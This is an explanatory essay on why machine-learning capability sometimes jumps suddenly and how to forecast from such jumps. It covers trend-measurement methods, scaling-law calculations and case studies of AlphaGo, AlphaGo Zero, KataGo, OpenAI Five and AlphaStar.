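# Compute, Data or Experience: Explaining Sudden Jumps in Machine Learning Capability and Forecasting from Them

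## What counts as a sudden jump, and what could cause one

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which programs acquire an ability from examples or from trial and error, instead of following rules written by a programmer. Most progress comes in small steps, but occasionally a new system does far better than earlier results suggested it would, and researchers disagree about why. Its developers may have spent more on computing, collected better examples, given the system more practice or found a new technique. Sometimes the jump is mainly due to a change in the test. The cause matters for forecasting because a gain that came from a larger budget will recur only while budgets keep growing, whereas a new technique remains available once found.

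A capability jump is a gain on some measure that is much larger than the earlier trend predicted. The definition needs a way to specify how much larger.

### Sizing a jump in years

AI Impacts, a research group, searched the history of technology for evidence on whether AI was likely to advance abruptly. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures each jump by how many years early the new result arrived. As its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains, AI Impacts divides the new gain by the average yearly rate of progress up to the previous data point, then subtracts the years that actually passed. Because of this subtraction, if a measure stays flat for a century and then makes up the lost ground all at once, the gain does not count as a jump.

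The size of a jump depends on how progress is measured. In an invented example, the best program in year 1 can complete tasks that take a person one minute. The figure rises to two minutes in year 2, four in year 3, eight in year 4 and 64 in year 5. If progress is measured in doublings, the old rate was one a year and the year 5 program added three. Three years of progress arrived in one, so the jump is two years. If progress is measured in minutes, the old rate was seven minutes over three years, or about 2.33 a year. The year 5 gain of 56 minutes is then worth 24 years of progress, so the jump is 23 years.

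A straight line fits those invented figures badly, so most people would choose repeated doubling instead. The choice of curve is less clear for real data. The SS Great Eastern, a giant steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, which steepens faster. AI Impacts chose its curves by judgement, and separately labelled a jump "robust" only if it departed from a clear earlier trend. Of its 38 trends, 12 contained a robust jump of 100 years or more, though the group had chosen the trends because they looked abrupt. Computer chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 contained no jump of more than ten years. Ten years is a high threshold for machine learning, where many data series cover less time than that.

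### How the scale can make or hide a jump

Chess and Go ratings use the Elo scale, on which a given gap between two players always corresponds to the same expected result. A lead of 400 points, for example, means odds of ten to one. Suppose a program gains 100 points every year and keeps playing an opponent rated 2,000. In the four years it takes to climb from 1,200 to 1,600, its expected score rises from 1% to 9%. In the four years from 1,800 to 2,200, it rises from 24% to 76%. The program's score against that opponent therefore surges and then levels off, even though its rating rises in a straight line.

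Accuracy on a test can mislead in the same way. If a problem takes ten steps and one slip ruins the answer, a program that gets each step right 60% of the time solves about 0.6% of problems. At 80% per step it solves 11%, and at 95% it solves 60%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, explains more generally that a pass/fail benchmark measures the probability that a hidden continuous score exceeds a threshold, so a smooth rise in that score can look like a sudden jump. This is one contested explanation of abilities that seem to emerge as models get larger. The treatise recommends using a continuous score instead of pass/fail where possible, and looking at easy and hard questions separately, before concluding that a jump is real.

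Taking a logarithm has the opposite effect. It reduced the 23-year jump above to a two-year jump, and it turns any steady doubling into a straight line. Whether progress counts as a jump therefore depends on the measure, and a claim that doesn't name the measure is hard to check.

### Six candidate causes

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Inference compute is the number the trained system uses to answer a question or choose a move. A chess program given a minute per move usually beats the same program given one second per move, with no further training.

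Data are examples that developers collect before training, such as web text, known protein structures or records of games between human masters. Experience consists of examples that the system generates during training by acting and having the result scored, such as the games a program plays against itself.

The fifth candidate is better methods, such as a new network design, a new training objective or a better way to search. Researchers call improvements in method "algorithmic progress" when they reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. The last candidate is measurement. A jump can appear because the test, the scoring scale or the testing conditions changed, or because the test happens to suit the new system.

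People often credit a jump to "more effective experience", which can mean either more trials or better sample efficiency, the amount a program improves per trial. A program might play ten million practice games where its predecessor played one million, or it might learn from one million games what its predecessor needed ten million to learn. The two changes may produce equally strong programs. But running many more trials is practical only where a computer can run the whole activity quickly, as with a board game. Better sample efficiency is most valuable where trials are slow, such as laboratory experiments that take three months each.

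### A scaling law and a worked calculation

For language models, researchers have a formula that relates two of these causes to performance. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind introduced it in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), and it reads

L(N,D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the model's loss, its average error in predicting text, so lower is better. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training text. E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for limited model size, and the third is the penalty for limited data. A and B set how large these penalties are, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu et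 al., 2024) refitted the formula to a reconstructed part of the original results and obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658.

Training compute is approximately C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

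Hoffmann and colleagues' model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training compute was 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12), or about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The size penalty is 0.081 and the data penalty is 0.075, and adding E gives a loss of 1.974. The table compares this with three other ways of allocating compute.

| Recipe | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss |
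|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 1.974 |
| Four times the size, a quarter of the text | 280 billion | 350 billion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 1.992 |
| Ten times the compute, shared equally | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^24 | 1.921 |
| Ten times the compute, all spent on size | 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^24 | 1.929 |

Every row extrapolates beyond the runs used to fit the formula, which went up to about 16 billion parameters and 318 billion tokens, according to *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026). The formula also assumes that the method and the kind of text stay the same.

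The first two rows show how a better method can stand in for compute. Both models used the same amount of training compute, and the only improvement is in how it was divided between model size and training text. With the second row's proportions, a developer would need about 1.86 times as much compute to reach Chinchilla's loss. Effective compute accounts for such gains by multiplying training compute by the efficiency gained from better methods and data. Measured against the older recipe, Chinchilla's 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP were equivalent to about 1.1 × 10^24. It is convenient to combine hardware and ideas in a single number, but that number depends on the recipe used as the baseline and often on the scale of the comparison.

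### Why the causes are hard to separate

Generating experience in a simulator takes compute. Each practice game requires operations to run both the game and the network that picks the moves, so a laboratory that trains on ten times as many games has normally used about ten times the compute. "It practised more" and "it had more hardware" can therefore describe the same increase in compute.

The benefits of model size and data also depend on each other. With Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula predicts a loss no lower than 1.892, however large the model. If compute is multiplied by a hundred and split between model size and text, the predicted loss is 1.886. Extra text is useful only if the model is large enough to use it, and extra parameters soon add little without more text.

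New methods make gains even harder to attribute, because some help only at large scale. Suppose that ten times the compute adds 10 points to a test score under the old method, that the new method adds nothing at the old compute budget, and that the two together add 40. Thirty of those points come from the combination, and there is no fair way to divide them between the method and the compute. Experiments that vary one factor at a time help, but few laboratories can afford to repeat a run at the largest scale, so the historical record shows several factors changing together. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, from the research institute Epoch AI, describes a period of a few months in which developers of language models scaled up inference compute, relied more on reinforcement learning (training in which a system tries actions and is adjusted according to a score) and had models write out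 their reasoning.

### Three measures of progress

Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict a very large body of text. Pretraining loss is the resulting model's average error on text it has not seen. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, defines the error on one token as its surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A token given one chance in two has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a token given one chance in four has a surprisal of 2 bits. The scaling law above uses natural logarithms, so its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A loss of 1.974 nats corresponds to a perplexity of 7.2, meaning the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.2 equally likely tokens. Loss does not measure ability in any natural unit, because a bit saved on a boilerplate licence notice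 counts the same as a bit saved on the decisive line of a proof. Losses are not comparable between companies either, because, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, companies cut text into tokens differently and use different datasets. Pretraining loss also leaves out everything after pretraining, including, as Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, the reinforcement learning stage. Mowshowitz notes that on OpenAI's own figures GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little on this measure.

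The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fitted the method behind it to 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The method gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and assumes that the model's score on the benchmark follows an S-shaped curve in the difference between the two. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. On a benchmark of standard steepness, a model one unit better scores 73% and a model two units better scores 88%. Because different models' sets of benchmarks overlap, the method can compare models that were never tested on the same one. Adding a constant to every capability and difficulty leaves the fit unchanged, as does stretching them all and flattening the curves to match. The paper therefore sets the zero and the unit by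 convention, using an old common-sense test called WinoGrande. GPT-5 scored 2.65 on that scale, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 154 on the rescaled index that Epoch publishes. The ratio between these scores is not meaningful, because the two scales have different zeros and units. The spacing between models also depends on the assumed S-curve, and a different curve would stretch some gaps and shrink others.

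A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has people with relevant expertise attempt a range of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long the successful attempts take. It then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In AXRP's *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), METR researcher David Rein said that guessing from file names which file holds a password takes seconds, writing a short script to process a table takes minutes, and repairing a neural network whose internal word representations someone has scrambled takes about eight hours. Minutes are real units with a true zero, but here they measure human labour, so the result depends on whom METR times. If the comparison group worked twice as fast, every horizon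 would halve. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, also pointed out that people who can solve a simple differential equation may do so as quickly as other people multiply two-digit numbers by hand, yet most would call the equation harder. Rein replied that METR wants to factor out expertise, because other benchmarks already cover it, and get closer to measuring something like the number of actions a task requires.

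One of these measures can show an unusual change when another does not. In 2026 OpenAI's loss figures broke sharply from their earlier trend while the ECI did not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report on a METR research note. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use additional output.

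### Level shifts and slope changes

The invented program reached 64 minutes in year 5, after a history of one doubling a year. This jump may be a level shift, a one-time gain after which the old rate resumes from the higher starting point. Every later milestone would then arrive two years earlier, and by year 11 the program would handle tasks of about 68 hours. The jump may instead be a slope change, a lasting change in the rate, in this case to three doublings a year. By year 11 the program would then handle tasks of about 280,000 hours, or about 140 years of full-time work. Both forecasts use the same data available in year 5.

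Both readings have defenders in real cases. When METR's time horizons began to grow faster, *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggested that reinforcement learning was just catching up with the scale of pretraining. If that catch-up ended soon, it would move the long-term trend forward once, by less than a year. *METR Time Horizons* instead reports a faster trend, with time horizons doubling about every 3.5 months rather than the seven originally estimated. In the AXRP interview, Rein's best guess was a doubling time of four months, but he held it with very low confidence and called fitting separate line segments to 10 or 15 points "pretty sketchy". *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two segments to OpenAI's figures and found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. This fit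 describes a change in slope, but the steeper segment covers less than a year.

The rate of progress can also change after a jump. The Fairey Delta 2 aircraft set an airspeed record in 1956 that was 19 years ahead of trend. The record had been rising by 16 miles per hour a year, and afterwards it rose by 129. As a working rule, AI Impacts kept the old trend after a single jump and accepted a faster trend only after two jumps in a row. This reduces the risk of reading too much into one result, but it delays recognition of a true acceleration.

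## Go, 2015 to 2017: human games, self-play and hardware

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid, each trying to surround more territory. A typical position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so a computer can examine only a tiny share of the possible continuations. Chess programs look some moves ahead and then score the position with a formula, but nobody could write a good enough formula for Go. In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0, becoming the first program to beat a professional on the full-sized board without a handicap. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) said people had thought this feat was at least a decade away.

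### The trend before AlphaGo

Amateur Go ranks rise from 30 kyu (a beginner) to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to about 7 dan, with professional grades above that. A one-grade gap between amateurs is worth about one handicap stone, a free move for the weaker player at the start. Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) combined server ratings, tournament results and programmers' estimates, and found that the best programs had gained about one stone a year for three decades. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeats her estimate that faster hardware accounted for around half of this gain.

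Progress was much less regular from year to year. In the Ing challenges of the 1990s, where the winner of a computer tournament played strong teenagers, the record handicap fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in a single year and did not change in another three.

Early programs such as GnuGo relied on handwritten rules about local shapes. *From GnuGo to AlphaGo Zero* places GnuGo at the 25th percentile of casual players. In 2006 programmers began to use Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out thousands of quick, partly random games from the current position and favours the moves that win most often. It needs no scoring formula, and a faster computer can play out more games. Faster processors had barely improved Go programs between about 2000 and 2006, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*. With the new search, strength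 scaled with hardware for the first time, according to *Trends and Observations in Computer Go*. Grace's data show a gain of about 100 Elo points per doubling of computation, with smaller gains for stronger programs.

According to Wikipedia's *Computer Go*, the program Zen reached 5 dan on the Go server KGS in 2011, using a 26-core machine. Progress then slowed, and by 2015 the best commercial programs, Zen and Crazy Stone, had reached only 6 dan.

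### The size of the jump

DeepMind ran a tournament between AlphaGo and rival programs, rating them on an Elo scale where 230 points correspond to about one amateur grade. Crazy Stone scored 1,929, AlphaGo scored 2,890 on a single machine, and the distributed version that played Fan Hui scored 3,140. AlphaGo's leads of 961 and 1,211 points correspond to 4.2 and 5.3 grades, which put it four to five years ahead of a trend of one grade a year. Handicap games gave a similar result, with the single-machine version winning 77% of its games against Crazy Stone when Crazy Stone started with four handicap stones.

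The size of AlphaGo's jump depends on the baseline. From Zen's 5 dan in 2011, AlphaGo gained 6.3 grades in a little over four years, which put it only about two years ahead of the trend. Part of its lead made up for slow progress after 2011, and AI Impacts' method does not count catching up as a jump. If that slow pace (one grade in four years) were the right baseline, the same ratings would give a jump of 17 to 21 years.

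People who extrapolated the long trend made good forecasts. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita used it to predict superhuman Go in four years, which Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, counted as one year off. The calculation is simple, since computer-go.info treats a top professional as equal to an amateur 9 dan, four grades above Zen in 2011. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, was among those who expected the milestone to take another decade. Brundage concluded that AlphaGo was perhaps "a few years ahead of schedule". A lead of that size is not extraordinary for computer games. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* records a four-year jump in 2008, although chess programs were gaining only about 50 Elo points a year, so the jump was much smaller in points than AlphaGo's.

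The next gains were more unusual. AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, was rated 3,739. AlphaGo Master, which won all 60 of its online games against top professionals in January 2017, was rated 4,858, and AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185 later that year. The total gain over Crazy Stone was 3,256 points in about two years, nominally 14 grades, or 12 years ahead of trend. The conversion into grades is unreliable here because no human plays at that level. Still, Grace (2020) found in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* that programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner to superhuman level, and AlphaGo covered the last part, from strong amateur upwards, in about two years.

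### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo kept Monte Carlo tree search and added two neural networks to guide it. The policy network assigns a probability to each legal move in a position, which narrows the search to a few plausible moves. The value network estimates who will win from a position, so the search can stop before the end of the game.

DeepMind trained the networks in three stages:

1. A policy network learned to predict human moves from about 28 million positions in games between strong players on KGS. It predicted the human's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier network. Training took three weeks on 50 GPUs, chips that carry out many calculations in parallel.
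2. A copy of this network played 1.28 million games against earlier versions of itself. After each batch of games, training made the moves of the winning side more likely and those of the losing side less likely. This took one day, and the copy then beat the original in more than 80% of games.
3. The improved copy played another 30 million games. DeepMind took one position from each and trained the value network to predict the winner, which took a week.

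The third stage, training a value network, shows why human games were not enough. When DeepMind trained the network on complete human games, its error was 0.19 on those games and 0.37 on new ones. It had memorised results instead of learning to judge positions. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same winner, so a full game provides far fewer independent examples than it has positions. Training on one position from each of 30 million self-play games gave almost equal errors, 0.226 on the training games and 0.234 on new ones. No archive of human games was large enough to supply that many independent examples.

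During a match, AlphaGo ran many simulations before each move. A simulation starts at the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest total of Q + u, where Q is the average result of earlier simulations through that move and u is a bonus for moves that the search has not explored much:

u = c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

P is the policy network's probability for the move, N is the number of visits to it so far, and c is a constant that DeepMind set to 5. Suppose there are only two moves. Move A has P = 0.7, 80 visits and an average result of 0.10, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Move B has P = 0.3, 20 visits and an average of −0.05. A's total is 0.53 and B's is 0.66, so the next simulation tries B even though A has the better average. After five more visits to B with the same average result, B's total falls just below A's and the search returns to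 A.

When a simulation reaches a new position, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of a playout. In a playout, a much cruder move predictor finishes the game, taking 2 microseconds per move instead of 3 milliseconds. The program then updates the averages along the path and starts another simulation. When time runs out, it plays the move with the most visits.

The search used the first-stage network, which imitated human players, rather than the stronger network from self-play. DeepMind found that the imitation network worked better in the search, presumably because people consider a variety of promising moves, while the self-play network had concentrated on a single move.

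### AlphaGo with parts removed

Silver and colleagues removed parts of the program to find out what each contributed, and measured the strength of what remained on the same machine, with 48 ordinary processors (CPUs) and 8 GPUs.

| Version of AlphaGo | Elo |
|---|---|
| Complete program | 2,890 |
| Without the value network | 2,416 |
| Without playouts | 2,177 |
| Without the policy network | 2,077 |
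| Search with the value network only | 1,655 |
| Policy network only, no search | 1,517 |
| Search with playouts only | 1,457 |

Search with playouts alone is essentially the older method, and DeepMind's version of it was 472 points weaker than Crazy Stone, so DeepMind's lead came from the networks. Adding the policy network to that version raised its rating by 959 points, adding the value network raised it by 620, and adding both raised it by 1,433. The policy network made the larger difference and had learned entirely from human games, so data was a major cause of the 2015 result.

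### How much was hardware?

The version of AlphaGo that played Fan Hui used 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs, while Crazy Stone ran on 32 CPUs. Brundage argued that much of AlphaGo's lead came from this difference in hardware. With a single GPU, AlphaGo had an Elo rating of 2,181, only about one grade above Crazy Stone. Hardware alone could move AlphaGo from amateur to professional strength. Brundage doubted that the same algorithms could have produced a superhuman program 10 or 20 years earlier.

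The ratings on other machines weaken this argument. On one machine with two GPUs instead of one, AlphaGo scored 2,738. That was 809 points above Crazy Stone, even though AlphaGo had 2 seconds per move and Crazy Stone had 5, and it was two thirds of the full network's 1,211-point lead. Going from two GPUs to eight added 152 points, and going from there to the full network of machines added 250. The single-GPU result seems to have been limited by a bottleneck, with 40 parallel searches waiting for one chip to evaluate their positions.

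With as many CPUs as AlphaGo, Crazy Stone would have gained an estimated 520 Elo points, less than half of AlphaGo's lead. AlphaGo had about 38 times as many CPUs, or a little over five doublings, and the estimate assumes 100 points per doubling, which is generous for a program that was already strong. AlphaGo's GPUs added far more computing power than its extra CPUs, but they would not have helped Crazy Stone, which had no neural networks to run on them.

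These figures cover only inference compute. Training the networks took about 29 days on 50 GPUs, and none of the tests measured how strong AlphaGo would have been with a tenth of that training compute.

### AlphaGo Zero and self-play

AlphaGo Zero, described by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, learned without any human games. It started with the rules and a network that initially chose moves at random. A single network now produced both move probabilities and an estimate of the winner, and the search no longer used playouts.

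The important change was to put the search inside the training loop. For every move in a practice game, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations. The share of visits that each move received was usually a better guide to good play than the network's first impression, because the search had looked ahead. Training then adjusted the network to match the search. If the network gave a move a probability of 10% and the search spent 640 of its 1,600 visits on it, the new target was 40%. At the end of the game, the actual winner became the target for the network's estimate of every position. In symbols, training reduced

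(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where z is the winner (+1 or −1), v is the network's estimate, p is its probability for a move and π is the search's probability for the same move, summed over all moves. A further small term discouraged extreme parameter values.

An improved network makes the next search stronger, and the stronger search gives the network better targets to learn from. The opponent improves at the same rate, so the games stay close enough to be informative. A new version replaced the current best as the player generating practice games only if it won more than 55% of 400 test games against it.

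After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero played like a beginner, greedily capturing stones. After 19 hours, its play took account of territory and of which groups of stones could survive. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, which DeepMind had trained over several months, and after 72 hours it beat that program 100–0.

| Program | Human examples | Self-play games | Training time | Hardware in matches |
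|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, October 2015 | About 28 million positions | About 31 million, without search | About 29 days on 50 GPUs | 176 GPUs, 1,202 CPUs |
| AlphaGo Zero, first run | None | 4.9 million, with search | 3 days | 4 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Zero, second run | None | 29 million, with search | 40 days | 4 TPUs |

TPUs are Google's own chips for neural networks. In its first run, AlphaGo Zero played about a sixth as many practice games as the 2015 program and became far stronger, so a larger number of games is a poor explanation for the improvement. Each game was much more useful because a search chose every move and produced a detailed target for training the network.

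Training AlphaGo Zero also took much more compute. The program spent about 0.4 seconds per move in self-play, so 4.9 million games of 150 moves amount to about 290 million seconds of play. Finishing them in three days would require about 1,100 machines running at once. If each machine had four TPUs, as in the program's matches, the total would be about 4,500 TPUs, in addition to the 64 GPUs that adjusted the network. On this rough estimate, far more hardware went into generating experience than into adjusting the network. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* reports that training compute rose by a factor of 300,000 between AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero.

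*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, which applied a generic version of the method to chess and shogi as well as Go. AlphaGo Zero had still used one special fact about Go, that rotating or reflecting the board does not change the game. This is not true of chess, where pawns move in only one direction. AlphaZero trained on thousands of TPUs for several days.

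### Human games, network design and search

DeepMind trained a second network with AlphaGo Zero's design on the human games from KGS. This network was stronger at first, but the self-play version beat it within 24 hours of training, even though the network trained on human games remained better at predicting professionals' moves.

The experiment does not separate the value of self-play examples from the value of compute, because AlphaGo Zero needed a great deal of compute to generate its examples. It could keep generating them for as long as its machines ran, whereas the human archive had a fixed size. The experiment also does not show that human games do harm. AlphaGo Master started from human games but used the same kind of network and the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, and it was already better than any human player. AlphaGo Zero beat Master by 89 games to 11 after its 40-day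 training run. Human games had contributed much of AlphaGo's strength in 2015, but two years later DeepMind no longer needed them.

In a separate experiment, DeepMind tested the effect of network design by training four networks on the same fixed set of self-play games, so the training data could not explain any difference between them. Changing from a standard convolutional network to a residual one, which has shortcut connections that make deep networks easier to train, added more than 600 Elo points. Combining the policy and value networks into one added about another 600. Each change was worth more than two and a half years of progress at the old rate. Researchers had already developed residual networks for image recognition, so the first gain came from work outside Go.

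Search made an even larger difference. It added 2,130 points to the network from the 40-day run, which was rated 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. The network alone was nearly as strong as the complete 2015 program on 176 GPUs, and more than 1,500 points stronger than that program's policy network. Better training had given the network much of the skill that earlier versions got from search during the game. AlphaGo Zero used 4 TPUs in its match against AlphaGo Lee, which used 48, so extra inference hardware cannot explain the second jump.

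### KataGo and Hex: compute, method and search as substitutes

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) presented KataGo, which learns by self-play like AlphaZero but with several improvements to the training process and the network. It needed about a fiftieth of the computation of comparable methods. In 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs, KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo, a Facebook program that had trained on thousands of GPUs for two weeks. Even 2,000 GPUs running for two weeks would use 28,000 GPU-days, 49 times KataGo's maximum of 570. KataGo came only 14 months after AlphaZero, so a small team could soon achieve a result that had required a giant company's hardware.

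Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured the effect of compute more systematically. He used Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, because the board can be any size. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style programs on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, using about 500 GPU-hours in all. Between random and perfect play, ten times the training compute added about 500 Elo points on every board size. A program with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the games. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven.

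Jones looked for sudden rises that might indicate a program had found a key insight, but saw none. Results on small boards predicted results on larger ones well. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found similar regularities in Connect Four and Pentago, and *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) points out that these regularities let a developer choose the best network size for a given budget before training starts.

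If Go had the same slope as Hex, a developer who adopted KataGo's method and kept compute fixed would gain about 850 Elo points from its fiftyfold saving. The slope for Go may be different. A smooth relationship between compute and Elo can also produce a sudden jump. On the Hex slope, a laboratory that increased its compute a hundredfold in one step would gain 1,000 points without a new method.

Jones also varied how far the programs searched during play. Ten times the training compute could replace about fifteen times the inference compute. Because extra training is done once and extra search is repeated on every move, training more uses less total compute for a program that will play many games.

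### The dispute over what Go showed

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had earlier debated the economist Robin Hanson about "foom", a very rapid rise in AI capability that leaves one project far ahead. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky pointed to how simple AlphaGo Zero was, how quickly it improved and how far ahead DeepMind was of everyone else. He understood Hanson's view to imply that a single laboratory should not have been able to get so far ahead, because progress would depend on many components that different groups develop and share. *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes Yudkowsky's related argument that AlphaGo contained very little innovation compared with earlier AI technology, "and yet it broke trends on Go performance".

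The experiments support much of this. Two changes to the network were worth about 600 points each, and adding the two networks to the search turned a mediocre program into one of professional strength. But how far AlphaGo broke the trend depends on where the trend starts, and against the 2011 trend its first version was only about two years early. The gains also look less abrupt when DeepMind's own versions are compared. AlphaGo gained 595 points in the five months after the Fan Hui match and another 1,119 in the next ten. Both gains work out to just over 110 points a month, about six times the old rate of one grade a year. Three dated versions are limited evidence, but they look more like faster progress over more than a year than a single leap. Gains then slowed to 327 points in the nine months before AlphaGo Zero appeared.

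Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who expects AI progress to be mostly continuous, emphasised how little anyone had invested in Go before DeepMind. The first well-funded group to enter a neglected field can make large gains, which should be rarer where many companies already compete. Grace's survey fits this explanation, since individuals, pairs or university groups had written most Go programs. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on AlphaGo, according to Brundage, while Facebook had one or two on its Go program, darkforest. Neural networks were already helping such small teams, and darkforest rose by two or three grades in a few months, so some of AlphaGo's gain would probably have come soon without DeepMind.

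But money for hardware was not enough. The largest version of darkforest used 64 GPUs and reached only 5 dan, below Zen and Crazy Stone, while AlphaGo with two GPUs was far stronger than both. Low earlier investment also explains the first jump better than the second, because DeepMind had already invested heavily before it gained another 1,446 points between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero. A defender of Christiano's reading could reply that one well-funded group had not exhausted the easy gains in two years. The slowdown in 2017 fits that explanation.

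Hanson accepted that innovation is sometimes lumpy but held that big lumps are rare and that most progress comes from many small improvements. The lumps in Go were larger than this would suggest, though there were several. He also objected that Go is narrow, so a strong program built around one simple tool is weak evidence about systems that must be good at many things and may need many different tools. AlphaZero's success at chess and shogi answers this only in part, because in those games, as in Go, both players see the whole board, each game has a definite result, and a computer can simulate any move exactly with very little computation. In 2019 DeepMind and OpenAI extended self-play to video games with hidden information, which required far more practice. Exact simulators that need little computation are rarely available outside games.

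## Dota 2 and StarCraft II, 2019: very large amounts of practice

Dota 2 and StarCraft II are video games with professional players, and both are harder for a computer than Go. Players act continuously instead of taking turns, and each side sees only the part of the map near its own units. A game of Dota 2 lasts about 45 minutes, in which OpenAI's program made around 20,000 decisions, more than a hundred times the number of moves in a game of Go. In 2019 OpenAI reached a very high level in Dota 2 and DeepMind did the same in StarCraft II. Both used reinforcement learning, but only DeepMind started from human games.

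### Results and restrictions

In Dota 2, two teams of five "heroes" try to destroy each other's base. OpenAI's program, OpenAI Five, beat the world champions, Team OG, 2–0 in April 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the program then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. Excluding the 3,140 games that the human side abandoned, its win rate was 99.0%.

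OpenAI limited the game to 17 of its 117 heroes, banned a few items, and used fixed scripts to decide what the heroes bought. The program received the game state as numbers, so it took in everything visible at once, while a person has to click around to find the same information. Its average reaction time was 217 milliseconds, close to the human figure of about 250. The hero limit may matter most. In small tests, training with 80 heroes slowed early progress by only about 20%. But when OpenAI (2019) expanded the main program's pool to as many as 25, its play with the new heroes reached only about the 95th percentile of players and was not improving fast enough to be ready for the match.

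StarCraft II is usually a contest between two players, who each build an economy and an army. DeepMind announced in *AlphaStar* (2019) that its program of the same name had beaten two professionals, TLO and MaNa, 5–0 each. Those games used one map and one of the three playable races, and the program did not have to move a camera around the map, as people do. A later prototype that used a camera lost to MaNa. The final version played all three races with a camera and a limit of 22 actions per five seconds. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that it ranked above 99.8% of rated players on the European server. It was not superhuman, since its ratings with the three races ran from 5,835 to 6,275 and TLO's was about 6,336.

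Earlier StarCraft programs had not beaten even strong casual players. But many of them could see the whole map or take thousands of actions a minute, so it is hard to compare AlphaStar with them and estimate how many years of progress the jump represents.

### Human games and human advice

OpenAI Five started with random parameters and used no human replays. It played 80% of its practice games against its current self and 20% against older versions, so that it would not forget how to beat them. Human knowledge came in through the reward, which OpenAI's staff wrote to give credit for gold, kills and other signs of progress, as well as for winning. When they rewarded only wins and losses in a one-on-one version of the game, training was about ten times slower and the program ended up weaker, according to OpenAI (2018).

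AlphaStar first learned to imitate people, using 971,000 replays from roughly the top fifth of players. Imitation alone put it above 84% of human players. DeepMind then trained twelve agents in a league, where the main agents trained to beat all the others and "exploiter" agents trained to find weaknesses in the others. Throughout this stage, the agents received a penalty for drifting too far from human play.

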